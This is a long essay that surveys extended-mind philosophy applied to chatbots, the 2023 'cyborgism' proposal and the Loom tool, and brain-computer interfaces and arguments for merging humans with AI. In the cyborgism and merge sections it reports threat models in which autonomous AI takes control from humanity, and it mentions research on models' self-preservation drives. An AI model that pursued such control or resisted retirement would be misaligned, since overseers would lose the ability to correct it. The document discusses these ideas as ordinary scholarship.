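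The maker of a chatbot can also change it, which makes the condition of past endorsement important. Suppose an update changes the time of the last bus in the governor's notes from 4:40 to 4:10 during the night. In the morning she would look up the time, find it easily and accept it. If those three conditions are enough, she already believes at midnight that the bus leaves at 4:10, although she is asleep and nobody has told her. Requiring that she endorsed the note in the past avoids this result, but it also rules out every note that the software wrote without her approval. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had inserted, but did not give a definite answer.

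An update may instead replace the language model and leave the notes unchanged, so the same notes could lead to different advice. Otto's case has no equivalent, because Otto does all the interpreting himself.

### Clark's work with Smart and Clowes

In a 2025 paper, Clark, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes mostly ask whether Digital Andy's store of documents extends the language model, rather than the usual question of whether a chatbot can extend a person's mind. For readers who doubt that a language model thinks, they are willing to call the combination an extended computational system. They find two difficulties, both of which are also relevant to people who use AI.

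The first is redundancy. The model had apparently been trained on some of Clark's philosophy. When the researchers switched off the document search and just told the model to impersonate Clark, some of its answers were nearly as good as before. Otto, by contrast, presumably has no copy of the address in his brain. Does an outside store still count if the same information is available inside? Smart and colleagues imagine that Inga starts using a notebook although she could remember the address, and compare her to someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper but could do it mentally. They conclude that having another method makes no difference, provided the person actually uses what she reads. So the governor's notes could be part of her mind even if she depends on them less than Otto depends on his.

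The other difficulty is who starts the search. Otto decides to open his notebook, but in Digital Andy a separate program searches the documents and passes the results to the model without the model requesting them. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system. According to a footnote, however, the authors disagree about how much this point matters and the view is Smart's, so the conclusion shouldn't be attributed to Clark. The difficulty does not arise for newer systems in which the model itself starts the search.

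Smart and colleagues also consider a helper called George who looks things up for Otto. If George responds to Otto's requests, or follows him closely enough to anticipate what he needs, they think George might be part of the network that supports Otto's beliefs. On this view, the governor's notes would not be disqualified just because software fetches them for her.

In an undated interview quoted by Downes (2025), Clark says that outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind if it is properly integrated with what the biological core knows. He expects people to get used to this through "more personalized" AI. Personalization alone does not ensure proper integration, however, since a chatbot can be highly personal and still fail on access or trust.

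### Does being coupled to a mind make something part of it?

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two of the thesis's best-known critics, argue that it confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. A mathematician's pencil and her calculation affect each other, but no thinking happens in the pencil. They argue that a defender of the thesis must first say what makes a process cognitive, then show that the outside process has that feature. They propose that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while ink on paper has meaning only because people have agreed to read it a certain way.

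A defender can reply that, for Clark and Chalmers, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because its entries guide his actions as memories would, not just because it is reliably connected to him. The connection matters because the entries could not guide him without it. The point about meaning is also open to a counterexample. Someone can picture a road sign and reason about what it permits. The sign has its meaning by convention, but picturing it is surely part of her thinking.

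Even so, the objection is a good one against anyone who infers from frequent exchanges or high mutual information that an AI has become part of its user. If a language model's internal states have meaning in their own right, which philosophers dispute, the model would pass the test that the notebook fails, but it might then be a second thinker rather than part of the user's mind.

Some later defenders of the thesis rely less on parity. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of extended mind theories, which emphasize that outside things complement the brain by doing what it can't do alone. This view suits language models, which do not work much like human memory. But its defenders can no longer use the main reply to Adams and Aizawa, which was that the notebook does the same job as a memory. Few people would call a telescope part of an astronomer's mind, even though it complements the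 eye.

### Trust and testimony

Automatic endorsement looks unwise if the notebook is a language model, because the model generates likely text, which can be false. A user who checks every answer keeps the model outside her mind, while one who checks nothing may make it part of her mind but will also believe its mistakes. This conflict between including the model in one's mind and avoiding its mistakes would exist even if people were good at judging when to check. Later sections report experiments on uncritical reliance.

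A defender of the conditions can reply that they describe what counts as a belief, not whether the belief is sensible. People also trust their memories by default, even though memories are often wrong. But Otto had accepted each entry in his notebook before he wrote it down, which gave him a reason to trust it. The governor has no such reason to trust a paragraph that appeared a second ago.

The kind of work also matters. *The extended hollowed mind* accepts the comparison of AI with calculators and search engines for procedures and lookups, but rejects it for reasoning that combines many ideas. A language model can do that reasoning for its user, who can then skip the effort that would have taught her to do it. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, similarly worry that AI is likely to substitute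 for students' own mental activity. If it does, it does little to extend their minds.

Another view is that a chatbot's answer is testimony, which the user should treat as she would a witness's statement. Gutoreva and colleagues, who favour treating AI as part of the self, describe how people handle testimony. People keep track of where a claim came from (source monitoring) and consider how competent the speaker is, what he stands to gain and whether he might be deceiving them. All these questions make sense for a chatbot that a company built and sells. If a user stops asking them, the testimony view holds that she has become a less careful listener, not that the chatbot has become part of her mind.

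Clark and Chalmers considered a related objection, that Otto gets his information by perception and Inga does not. They replied that calling it perception already assumes that the notebook is outside the system, which is the point in dispute. The objection about testimony can be answered the same way, but the answer is convincing only for some of what a chatbot produces. A bus time that the governor dictated in March and reads back in June is much like a line from her own diary, while reading an argument she has never seen before, from a model trained by strangers, is much more like being told something. A single chatbot response may well contain both kinds of material.

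### System 0

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Chiriatti and colleagues have proposed the term "System 0" for AI that influences thought before either system operates. In Gutoreva and colleagues' version of the idea, AI affects what people attend to and trust before they consciously deliberate, at a level ordinary oversight can't reach.

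The governor might come home to 200 emails about the school. Her software puts six at the top and summarizes the rest in a paragraph. She reads the six carefully and changes her mind about one point, but the software has already selected which parents' arguments she will weigh. Unlike Otto, who knows when he is consulting his notebook, she may not notice the software's influence.

The parity principle gives some reason to count the software as part of her mind. The brain also filters what a person notices before she deliberates, and Clark and Chalmers pointed out that many cognitive processes are unconscious. But a newspaper editor also selects what readers will think about, and nobody counts the editor as part of a reader's mind. The software follows one person more closely than the editor does, though that is a difference of degree. System 0 could accurately describe a strong influence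 on thinking even if the AI were entirely outside the mind. Gutoreva and colleagues go further by treating the person and the AI as one system, so they want safety designed into the pair.

The claim about oversight is also too strong. The governor can't notice an argument that never reached her, but a colleague could read all 200 emails and compare them with the six.

### Conditions for a cognitive partner

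Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*, adapt the 1998 conditions to AI. Bloom's taxonomy is a widely used list of six levels of learning. Their Augmented Cognition Framework gives each level two versions, one for a person alone and one for a person working with AI, and adds a seventh level for managing the partnership. An AI counts as a "cognitive partner" when four conditions hold:

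- **Reliability:** the AI is consistently available, and the person routinely turns to it.
- **Integration:** she uses its output directly in her reasoning, without fully verifying it first.
- **Automatic endorsement:** within suitable subjects and levels of confidence, she accepts what it produces unless she has a reason to override it.
- **Reciprocal adaptation:** she adjusts how she thinks to make use of the AI, and her directions shape its output.

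The revised criteria for counting an AI as part of a person's mind no longer require the person to have endorsed the information in the past, so newly written text can qualify. They add a requirement that the person and the AI adapt to each other, but the AI's side of this is easy to meet. Even a calculator would meet it, because its output depends on the keys an accountant presses.

Ayodele and colleagues first call AI "categorically different" from earlier tools because it takes part in reasoning and doesn't only work on the things a person reasons about. In response to the objection that statistical packages and theorem provers also take part in reasoning, they concede that tool and partner are better understood as a continuum. They still place language models at a qualitatively different point on it, because these models produce new inferences that a person has to evaluate. The concession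 seems right, but it leaves the framework with no point where a tool becomes a partner. It also makes the contrast between tool and partner a poor guide to what counts as part of an extended mind. Clark and Chalmers were willing to include a pocket calculator that is always at hand, even though a calculator is a separate assistant.

Ayodele and colleagues argue that when the four conditions hold, asking whether the person or the AI had a thought is as arbitrary as asking which of two brain regions had it. But their own teaching plan depends on answering that question, because students must recognize when an apparent understanding is really borrowed from the AI and show that they can eventually work without it. They call the failure to do so "fluent incompetence". Students must also spot invented content, which is hard to reconcile with automatic endorsement. To address this, they limit the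 trust to suitable subjects, but a student needs to know a subject fairly well to tell whether it is suitable.

### What turns on the answer

Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, a stranger who burns it has done something like damaging his brain, which is a more serious wrong than destroying his property and causing him a great deal of trouble.

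We can explain why burning it is cruel without the thesis. Stealing a blind man's cane is a serious wrong, whether or not the cane is part of him, because of what he can no longer do. The thesis matters more when the victim would not notice any loss. If a company changes one of the governor's notes and she never finds out, then as a customer she has been given a faulty product, but on the extended view the company may have altered one of her beliefs without her consent. The thesis also matters for privacy. Telakivi and colleagues point out that when other parties control an AI aid and collect data from it, its user can't control who has access to the contents of her mental life.

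Whether a device is part of a person's mind may also affect how much praise or blame the person deserves. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Ilari, a young athlete with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. A smartwatch learns to detect the signs and reminds him to calm down, and he behaves much better. If the watch is part of Ilari, the self-control seems to be his. If the watch only helps him, he may deserve less credit than when he managed without it, or just as much, since he always meant well. In a stronger case, a woman, Mari, has such difficulty controlling her impulses that she can't make free choices. A shirt with sensors then improves her control enough for others to hold her responsible in that area of her life. These devices are hypothetical, but the technology for many like them already exists.

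According to Telakivi and colleagues, a device can be part of the process by which someone thinks without being part of the agent who answers for the result. To decide about the agent, they would ask whether she is in control or somebody is manipulating her. So if the governor sends parents the wrong bus time, the mistake is not necessarily hers just because the note was part of her memory. She might be at fault if she had misheard the time and dictated it herself, but she would have a good excuse if the company had changed it overnight.

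## Cyborgism: working closely with a language model while the human steers

In cyborgism, a person and a language model think together as closely as possible, but the person alone decides where the thinking goes. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed it in 2023 to people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what humans want. They hoped to speed up alignment research without helping anyone build AI that acts on its own. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an alignment company, coined the name, which is unrelated to the workplace studies that call some office workers cyborgs.

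The usual plan at the time was to build automated research assistants. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which models would do more and more of the alignment research while people mostly supervised. Kees and janus compared this approach to the first cars, whose builders replaced the horse with an engine but kept the carriage. They thought researchers were asking which human jobs a model could take over and overlooking what it could do that no human assistant could.

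### Why not build a better assistant?

Kees and janus started from base models, which only predict text, and called them simulators. Given the opening of a quarrel, such a model will continue it on either side, without aiming for a particular ending. The base models of 2023 did tasks poorly for four reasons. They drifted from any goal. They became less coherent over long documents, partly because a mistake became part of the text they were continuing and made further mistakes more likely. They had no information about the present situation, including the date, unless the user supplied it. The quality of their writing also varied enormously.

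These traits are useful to someone looking for ideas. A model that wanders will follow any line of thought, and it will readily reason from an absurd premise. It can also look at a problem afresh whenever the user clears the context, which people find very hard to do. Uneven quality matters little if the user reads twenty attempts and keeps the best.

Meanwhile, companies were training base models to become assistants. Kees and janus thought this was harmful because it narrowed what users could get out of a model and made the model behave more as if it had goals, which nobody could inspect. They argued that the four weaknesses were what still kept models from being powerful autonomous agents, so anyone who fixed them brought such agents closer. They expected these agents to eventually take control of the future away from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. They also thought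 automated researchers would arrive too late to help much, because a model would become really useful only shortly before it became dangerous. Building a system that only answered questions would not avoid the problem, because it would need the same fixes.

They proposed leaving the base model as it was and having a person supply what it lacked. They defined a cyborg as a combination of human and artificial thought in which only human preferences coordinate the thinking. The human is in control "because the human is the only one steering". This person needs special tools and a good feel for what the model will do next.

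They contrasted this with a genie, an AI that carries out an order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next one. The person chooses the goal but leaves every later decision to the genie and can't see how it makes them. A genie is a separate assistant, or a delegated agent if the job is long. In a cyborg, the AI is an integrated partner, with the added condition that the human steers.

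### Loom

Kees and janus's main example of a tool for cyborgs was Loom, a program that janus wrote. In 2020 janus was spending hours a day with GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, through a text adventure game called AI Dungeon. The game showed one continuation at a time, and a retry took about 15 seconds. The first continuation was usually far worse than the best of many, and several were often worth keeping, so janus copied the alternatives into documents and later into a branching diagram. Janus then used a web program that ran many copies of the game at once, and wrote Loom after getting direct access to the model. OpenLoom, a proposed common standard for such programs, traces the idea to a February 2021 paper by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell.

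The user types an opening, and Loom uses the model to generate several continuations and shows them together. Loom's *glossary / ontology* calls each piece of text a node and each continuation a child of the text it continues. The user can pick one child and generate again from there, delete the poor ones, edit the text, or go back to an earlier node and start another branch. Loom saves all the branches and can also shade the words according to the probability the model assigned them.

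Suppose the school governor wants objections to the closure that she hasn't thought of. A base model may not answer a direct question, so she gives it a document to continue: "Minutes of the parents' meeting. Mrs Hall said that what worried her most was". Loom returns four continuations. Mrs Hall worries about the bus in one and about the war memorial in the playground in another. In the third she keeps repeating her own name, and in the fourth she accuses the council of taking bribes. The governor deletes the last two. She already has an answer about the bus, so she continues from the memorial and asks for four more. Three discuss the cost of moving it. In the fourth, Mr Hall replies that the school is the only place where the village still meets. None of her drafts deals with that, so she keeps it, changes "Mr Hall" to "The vicar" to get a different kind of speaker, and generates again.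 Later she returns to the bus and starts a second branch there.

She has typed one opening and changed a name, and the rest of her contribution was choosing which passages to keep. She also begins to learn how the model behaves. For example, if she keeps a clumsy passage, the next ones are likely to be clumsy too.

This was how janus normally worked, but on a much larger scale. They generated fewer than five continuations for each choice on average, but sometimes more than a hundred, and they usually chose again within a paragraph. When they wrote anything themselves, it was often half a sentence or a single word. Their largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

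In *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide published in May 2023, ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees give more practical advice. They used five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than three further down. They also note that choosing a branch gives the model information even if the user types nothing, because the chosen text becomes part of what the model continues.

### Did base models lack goals?

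A base model's training rewards only accurate prediction. Kees and janus inferred that such a model would never make a less accurate prediction to steer the text toward a particular outcome, though it might work out what was likely to come several words later. Their inference is a good reason to think that GPT-3 would have had no plan of its own for the governor's minutes.

The vicar in the minutes might have one, however. If she let him speak for several pages, the model would portray a man trying to save his village school. *The Compleat Cybornaut* conceded that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could produce statements that showed intention or planning. It found it somewhat reassuring that the models tended not to stick to those plans over long exchanges, but it was describing the models of early 2023. A model that predicts text better should also keep a determined character more consistent, so improvements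 in base models would weaken the argument even if nobody trained them to be assistants.

The evidence that assistant training adds goals was weaker. Kees and janus relied mainly on what users notice when they try both kinds of model, which is that ChatGPT plays a single character who tries to answer the question, usually in the same sort of way. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes a related effect called mode collapse, in which models with this training gave similar answers even when the user turned up the randomness, and small changes to the prompt made less difference than they did with a base model. Kees and janus considered this convergence typical of something pursuing a goal. But something without goals can also give the same answer every time, as a recorded announcement does, so a lack of variety is weak evidence of goals. The question mattered more in 2023 than it does now, because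 companies have since deliberately trained models to pursue goals over many steps.

One commenter also defended some of the training that Kees and janus disliked. Kees and janus had described companies as fixing embarrassments that alignment researchers could ignore. The commenter replied that if a model writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when it isn't playing a role, it has learned something false about the world, and a researcher who relies on it should want that fixed.

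Kees and janus stated the danger from autonomous agents as a core claim and did not argue for it. A reader who accepts the claim could still doubt that cyborgism would reduce the danger much. A few alignment researchers who choose not to improve agents can avoid adding to the danger, but they cannot slow down the companies that are building agents to sell.

### Who steers?

In the discussion of the proposal, the researcher David Scott Krueger objected that nobody knows how to say whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. He considered this the most fundamental objection. A supporter agreed that it was important but asked whether the problem was any worse for cyborgs than for other systems with a human in the loop, and said that working out how to keep the human fully in control was the whole point. Krueger answered that a clean, well-understood interface would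 help, but admitted that this was a lot to ask of AI development at the time.

Another participant thought the objection was mostly personal. Someone might not want to become a cyborg if it meant no longer being themselves, but a passive AI added no more risk to the world than other technology. Krueger replied that he was worried about the world too. A person who joins such a pair without understanding it might end up in control, but the machine might instead, or control might fall somewhere in between. He thought only the first outcome was likely to be safe enough. A further reply suggested that failure would look more like the pair developing new goals, which neither the person nor the machine had before, than like a struggle for power.

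Loom makes that last possibility easy to imagine. Suppose the governor always keeps the most vivid continuation because it is the most interesting to read. After twenty choices, the imagined meeting has become a riot, and she is far more alarmed about the real one. The model had no goal of alarming her, and she made every choice herself without ever deciding to take the story in that direction.

A commenter who was enthusiastic about cyborgism made the most direct criticism of its definition. The commenter wrote that "the human is doing the steering" captured an important truth but was false without qualification. Kees and janus had drawn thinking as a path with human and artificial stretches, and the commenter pointed out that steering also happens in the artificial ones. The commenter asked how similar the human and AI roles are, how this would change as models improved, and what to make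 of simulated characters that seem to pursue goals.

The arithmetic of choosing gives some support to both sides. If the governor picks one of five continuations twenty times in a row, she reads only a hundred short passages but selects one of 5²⁰ possible paths, or about 95 trillion. This helps explain how janus could exert what they called surprisingly precise control while writing almost nothing. But she can pick only from the continuations she sees. If the model mentions the village's need for a meeting place in one continuation out of a thousand, she has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it among five continuations, and less than a 10 per cent chance among a hundred.

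The human can always type in her own ideas, so the model can't keep her from using anything she has already thought of. It has the most influence over the ideas she would not have had alone, which are also her main reason for using it.

Kees and janus could reply that steering, as they define it, requires preferences, and a base model has none. This reply is partly convincing. If the governor notices that the model keeps returning to the cost of moving the memorial, she can change the opening and the model won't try to return to that subject, whereas an agent with a goal might. But if she doesn't notice, a steady bias in the model's output affects her letter in the same way whether or not it comes from a preference. Control of a cyborg therefore depends partly on how well the person knows the model's habits. That is why Kees and janus put so much emphasis on training people to predict the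 model, though people who feel they know a model well may be mistaken.

Loom's invention is a difficult case for the claim that only the human steers. While janus was still using the improvised web program, a character in one of their generated stories began to describe a "Loom of Time" with which people prune and weave possible histories. Janus started a new branch to ask about it, and the model eventually produced an operating manual for the device. In janus's account, the manual put into words what had been "crouching" in their mind, and their own choices had brought it about. But they had not expected a manual, and they found the nature of their control mysterious. It is hard to say how much of the design came from janus and how much from GPT-3, as one would expect if the model were an integrated partner.

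Working very closely with a model can also affect how well a person judges what they read. A commenter called Flipnash, who had built something similar, reported that the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text had disappeared, much as a player stops feeling the controller in a video game. Flipnash warned others about lost sleep, and about models that continue a despairing train of thought for as long as the user does. Janus knew the feeling of a missing barrier and had designed interfaces to produce it. Janus thought that seeing many continuations side by side gave some protection, because it shows how arbitrary each one is, but was still affected by some passages that felt true.

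### Usefulness without agency

Cyborgism needs tools that become more useful without becoming more like agents, and Kees and janus admitted that this is difficult. Improvements to Wikipedia meet this condition, but few other improvements do. They gave the example of a missile. Its designer can improve the shape and the aiming system but cannot predict the wind, which limits accuracy. A computer that corrects the course in flight overcomes this limit, but the missile then does a little of the pursuing itself. Each further step like this is worth taking for its own sake, and eventually the designer has built an agent.

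They also foresaw that records of human steering would tempt people to automate it. Every choice in Loom shows which continuation a person preferred to the alternatives, and a developer could use these choices to train a model to do the choosing. The prototype coding agent Hedwig already learns from records of human steering, though only about when and how to consult its user.

Kees and janus's long-term plan depended on such records. They speculated that the brain contains a predictor much like a language model, which people use to imagine what a friend would say or how a plan might fail. They had no background in neuroscience and called the idea extremely speculative. They thought a language model might one day extend that predictor, and they proposed adjusting models to individual users with data from earlier sessions and, much later, adding signals from the brain. They conceded in a footnote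 that this could slide into ordinary work on making models more like agents. They gave no rule for telling when that had happened, and offered only constant vigilance and a willingness to abandon a line of work.

The greatest worry in "Cyborgism" is that other people would use the same tools to build more powerful AI faster. The paper considers avoiding public demonstrations and programs that work without setup, and keeping tools secret if that is not enough. It acknowledges that these barriers would also make the tools less useful to alignment researchers.

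### The evidence

Kees and janus called most of their evidence anecdotal, and much of it was janus's own experience. Janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been a great direct help with alignment research because it was still too weak. It had suggested framings and proposals, and there was a running joke that whenever a collaborator had an idea, GPT had suggested it days or months earlier. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 was useful, because thousands of pages of generated proposals will contain many good ideas by chance, and somebody still has to recognize them among the bad ones.

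The indirect benefits are more convincing. Heavy users of GPT-3, including janus, knew by 2020 that a model often does better if it writes out its reasoning, about two years before this was widely known. They also noticed mode collapse, which a person who reads one answer at a time could easily miss. But these are discoveries about language models, and they don't show that the method produces better research on anything else. Long immersion could also mislead. When the quality of their stories suddenly rose, janus was at times almost convinced that the company had upgraded the model or that the model was learning from them. Neither was true, and janus came to attribute the improvement to their own selections.

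*The Compleat Cybornaut* gives a further reason for caution. It distinguishes work that tolerates unexpected turns from work that doesn't. A story can absorb a strange sentence, but one false claim in a scientific paper makes the model more likely to continue it as a bad paper. *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests that technical alignment research is probably like the scientific paper in this respect, so the method may suit its intended subject less well than it suits fiction. It suggests that the method would help with parts of the research, such as surveying the literature, but that models of the time could not come up with decent new theorems or experiments. Other critics doubted that a human and a model working this way could ever be fast enough, since the human has to read everything.

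### Cyborgism by 2026

In 2023 the programme was already using chat models alongside base models. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes generating ideas with a base model from the GPT-3 family and then refining the promising ones in ChatGPT. It predicted that companies would release fewer of their best models in base form. At the time, OpenAI offered the base version of GPT-4 only to a limited group of researchers.

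The leading AI products of 2026 are trained to do much of what Kees and janus hoped to leave to people. A coding agent can work on a task for a long time and explore its environment on its own. Even a user who redirects it every minute is steering a system that developers have trained to pursue goals, and Kees and janus meant their definition of a cyborg to exclude such systems.

Loom itself has remained a tool for enthusiasts. In *loom*, the public code for the original version, the programmer socketteer describes it as experimental, unstable and poorly documented. People who asked about newer versions in 2023 learned that these were mostly proprietary. Others have since made the idea easier to use. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists a version for the note-taking program Obsidian that produces a new set of continuations from several companies' models with a single keystroke.

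The literature on cyborgism as a method has stayed small. The Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* sequence has six posts. In February 2026, the introduction to LessWrong's *Cyborgism* topic page was still a stub, although the page listed newer posts, several of them about interface design. One is *Pantheon Interface*, which Kees wrote with Sofia Vanhanen in 2024.

By then janus had joined Anima Labs, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour and possible inner life of language models. *A Conversation with Anima Labs Part I* (Cube Flipper, 2026) places the group near a loose community known as "the borgs", who interpret models' outputs directly and take seriously what models report about their own internal states. Most academic researchers give such reports much less weight, and critics accuse the borgs of finding what they hope to find. The borgs' favourite model is Claude 3 Opus, which is a chat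 assistant from Anthropic rather than a base model. They campaigned to stop its retirement because they found its personality unusually interesting. Anima Labs lists models' drives to preserve themselves among its research themes, whereas janus had once preferred base models partly because they seemed to have no drives.

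## Connecting brains to AI directly

Kees and janus worked with a screen and keyboard, and left the use of brain signals for much later. Several companies are now building brain-computer interfaces, which have let paralysed people in clinical trials use a computer or speak through one. Some of the people behind these companies also want healthy people to merge with AI, so that a person and an AI system would think almost as one. Supporters of merging often use the patients as examples, though their argument is about the future.

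### From neural signals to a cursor

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons, and the implant sends them wirelessly to a computer.

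Software called a decoder then has to work out what he is trying to do. Suppose one neuron normally fires 20 times a second but 30 times when he intends to move his hand right, and another does the same for the left. A very simple decoder could subtract the second rate from the first and move the cursor right at half a centimetre a second for each extra firing. If the rates are 30 and 20, the cursor goes right at five centimetres a second. If both rise to 30 because something has startled him, the cursor stays still. Real decoders combine far more signals and have to handle a lot of noise.

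Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's collection of the company's published figures, reports that participants begin by trying to move a hand. After a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand, and the cursor goes where they want.

Speech decoding works similarly, but the electrodes read areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. The decoder turns their activity into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and then into words. Neuralink's second speech participant, Kenneth Shock, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. According to *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε!* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, engineers calibrated his system by having him say sentences aloud, then mouth them silently, and finally only imagine saying them. A computer speaks the decoded words in a copy of the voice he had before his illness.

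### What patients can do in late 2026

By 28 January 2026, Neuralink had 21 participants, and its trials were open in four countries. The company measures cursor control in bits per second. Correctly picking one square out of 1,024 every second conveys 10 bits per second, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Neuralink puts the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. It says that several participants have reached that range and that one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by linking letters to imagined movements of ten fingers.

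These are the company's own figures, and "up to" describes the best results rather than typical ones. The threads in Arbaugh's brain partly pulled out after his operation. Neuralink says it made changes and got a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. At the end of October 2026, no health authority had approved any Neuralink device for general use.

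Among the fastest speech results, a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with an ALS patient in 2023, according to the Russian-language article *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026). Neuralink now claims 75 words a minute, El Español reported in *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), though the newspaper contrasts the company's announcements with the peer-reviewed papers of academic groups. In October, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant who can no longer speak, building new features with him. He used one to phone his wife. Only one participant has tried these prototypes, and the company has not published detailed data on their speed, accuracy or reliability, according to the Polish site Chip.pl in *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026).

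A device outside the skull avoids surgery, but it picks up a weaker and more blurred signal. A common type is a cap that records electroencephalography (EEG), the faint electrical activity that reaches the scalp. In 2025 Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined an EEG cap with AI software that helped users reach their goals. A participant with paralysis hit targets on a screen at 3.9 times his rate without the software. This result depends on both the cap's readings and the software's guesses, so it is a poor measure of how well the cap works by itself.

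Arbaugh used to have to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth, so control of a cursor was an enormous gain. But Vance describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the implant does. It gives him something like a mouse. The machine learning in the decoder translates his intended movements and doesn't suggest ideas, so the system isn't an integrated partner, even though part of it is inside his head. If he used the cursor to work through an argument with a chatbot, the chatbot might be an integrated partner, as it might be for someone using a keyboard.

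### Plans for healthy people

Companies that hope to sell to healthy people have demonstrated much less. Subsense, a Californian start-up, wants users to inhale charged particles that a cap with magnetic coils would control once they reached the brain. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company displayed a non-working cap and is still experimenting on mice. Its new adviser, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain.

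Conduit is trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery. Bashkansky (2026), who had recently joined as a founding researcher, explains its method in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. The company records people's brain activity along with what they are doing, such as the text they are writing. It then trains a model to predict text with a similar meaning from the brain activity alone.

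Bashkansky's main evidence is that predictions improve steadily with more data. Conduit converts the predicted text and the real text into lists of numbers, much as Digital Andy's software did, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This similarity rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of recording. So after going from 100 hours to 1,000, Conduit would need 10,000 hours in total to raise the score by the same amount again. The trend gives Conduit a reason to collect far more data, but it doesn't show how often a user would recognise the decoded text as what she meant.

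In 2017 Musk estimated that people without disabilities would be able to use Neuralink's technology in about eight to ten years, or by about 2027, depending heavily on regulators and results with patients. The science-fiction writer and technologist Ramez Naam thought it might take fifty years before people got such devices for reasons other than disability, and said he hoped he was wrong.

### The argument for merging

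The general argument for merging has three premises:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans.
2. People who stay separate from it will lose their influence over what happens.
3. A faster connection would keep them involved.

If all three are true, people have a strong reason to build such connections before AI gets too far ahead. The best-known supporters all accept roughly this argument but worry about different things.

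Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, worried mainly about conflict. His 2017 essay *The Merge* argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He preferred that humans and AI form a single team whose members care about one another, and thought a merge was probably the best case. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.

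Altman's essay doesn't depend on brain implants. He wrote that people might merge with AI by plugging electrodes into their brains or simply by becoming very close friends with a chatbot, and he believed the merge had already begun. As evidence, he said that phones control what people do, social media feeds control how they feel, and search engines control what they think. He had found the algorithms very hard to resist himself. In these examples, people lose control by becoming closely connected to software, which counts against the third premise.

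The conflict argument also assumes that AI will want to dominate and that joining with it would remove the rivalry, even though humans belong to one species and still fight wars.

In interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), Musk argued for Neuralink on the grounds that people communicate with computers extremely slowly, especially when they type with two thumbs on a phone. He thought that if communicating with people is too slow, AI will go its own way, and that the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on them. He wanted AI to become a "tertiary layer" of the mind, alongside the cortex and the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion. People would feel they had solved a problem themselves, even if the AI part had found the answer. He said those who stayed separate might end up like house cats, and that this would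 be a good outcome.

Musk wanted billions of people to have such an AI, so that no one person or company could control all of it. This would require wide distribution as well as a fast connection. He has also argued that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast connection would give them "the option to go along for the ride" (quoted in *Wiring the Brain for AI*). But people who kept up with AI in this way might still have no say in how it develops.

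Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more cautious case in a 2023 essay. He expected somebody to build a superintelligent AI eventually unless a world government could watch everyone with a powerful computer. Such an AI might think a thousand times faster than people, and no group of humans using tools with their hands could compete with it. Even if many rival AIs kept one another in check, he feared that humans would become the AIs' pets. He therefore wanted people and computers to work together much more closely, beginning with drawing programs in which an artist and an AI take turns revising the same picture. Brain-computer interfaces would later cut the time for each exchange from seconds to milliseconds.

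Buterin also thought that this might be a safer way to develop AI, because people who give feedback at each step of a decision have less reason to hand the high-level planning to a machine. Kees and janus similarly hoped that humans would do all the steering, but Buterin is willing to go much further and regarded uploading human minds to computers as a possible later stage.

Many people who reject the conclusion accept the first premise. The second is less certain, because people can influence a system without matching its speed. A board of directors can control a company even though its members know less about the work than the staff do. Supporters of merging can reply that directors understand their employees fairly well and can dismiss them, and that people may not be able to do either with a superintelligent AI. Even if they are right, they still need to show that a faster connection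 would help.

### Merge Labs

Investors have put a lot of money behind the idea. Merge Labs, which is named after it, announced itself on 15 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), Bloomberg put the company's first funding round at $252 million, while a source told TechCrunch it was $250 million. The reported investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who made his fortune in video games. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that the company plans to use ultrasound rather than electrodes, hoping to reach more neurons with less invasive hardware.

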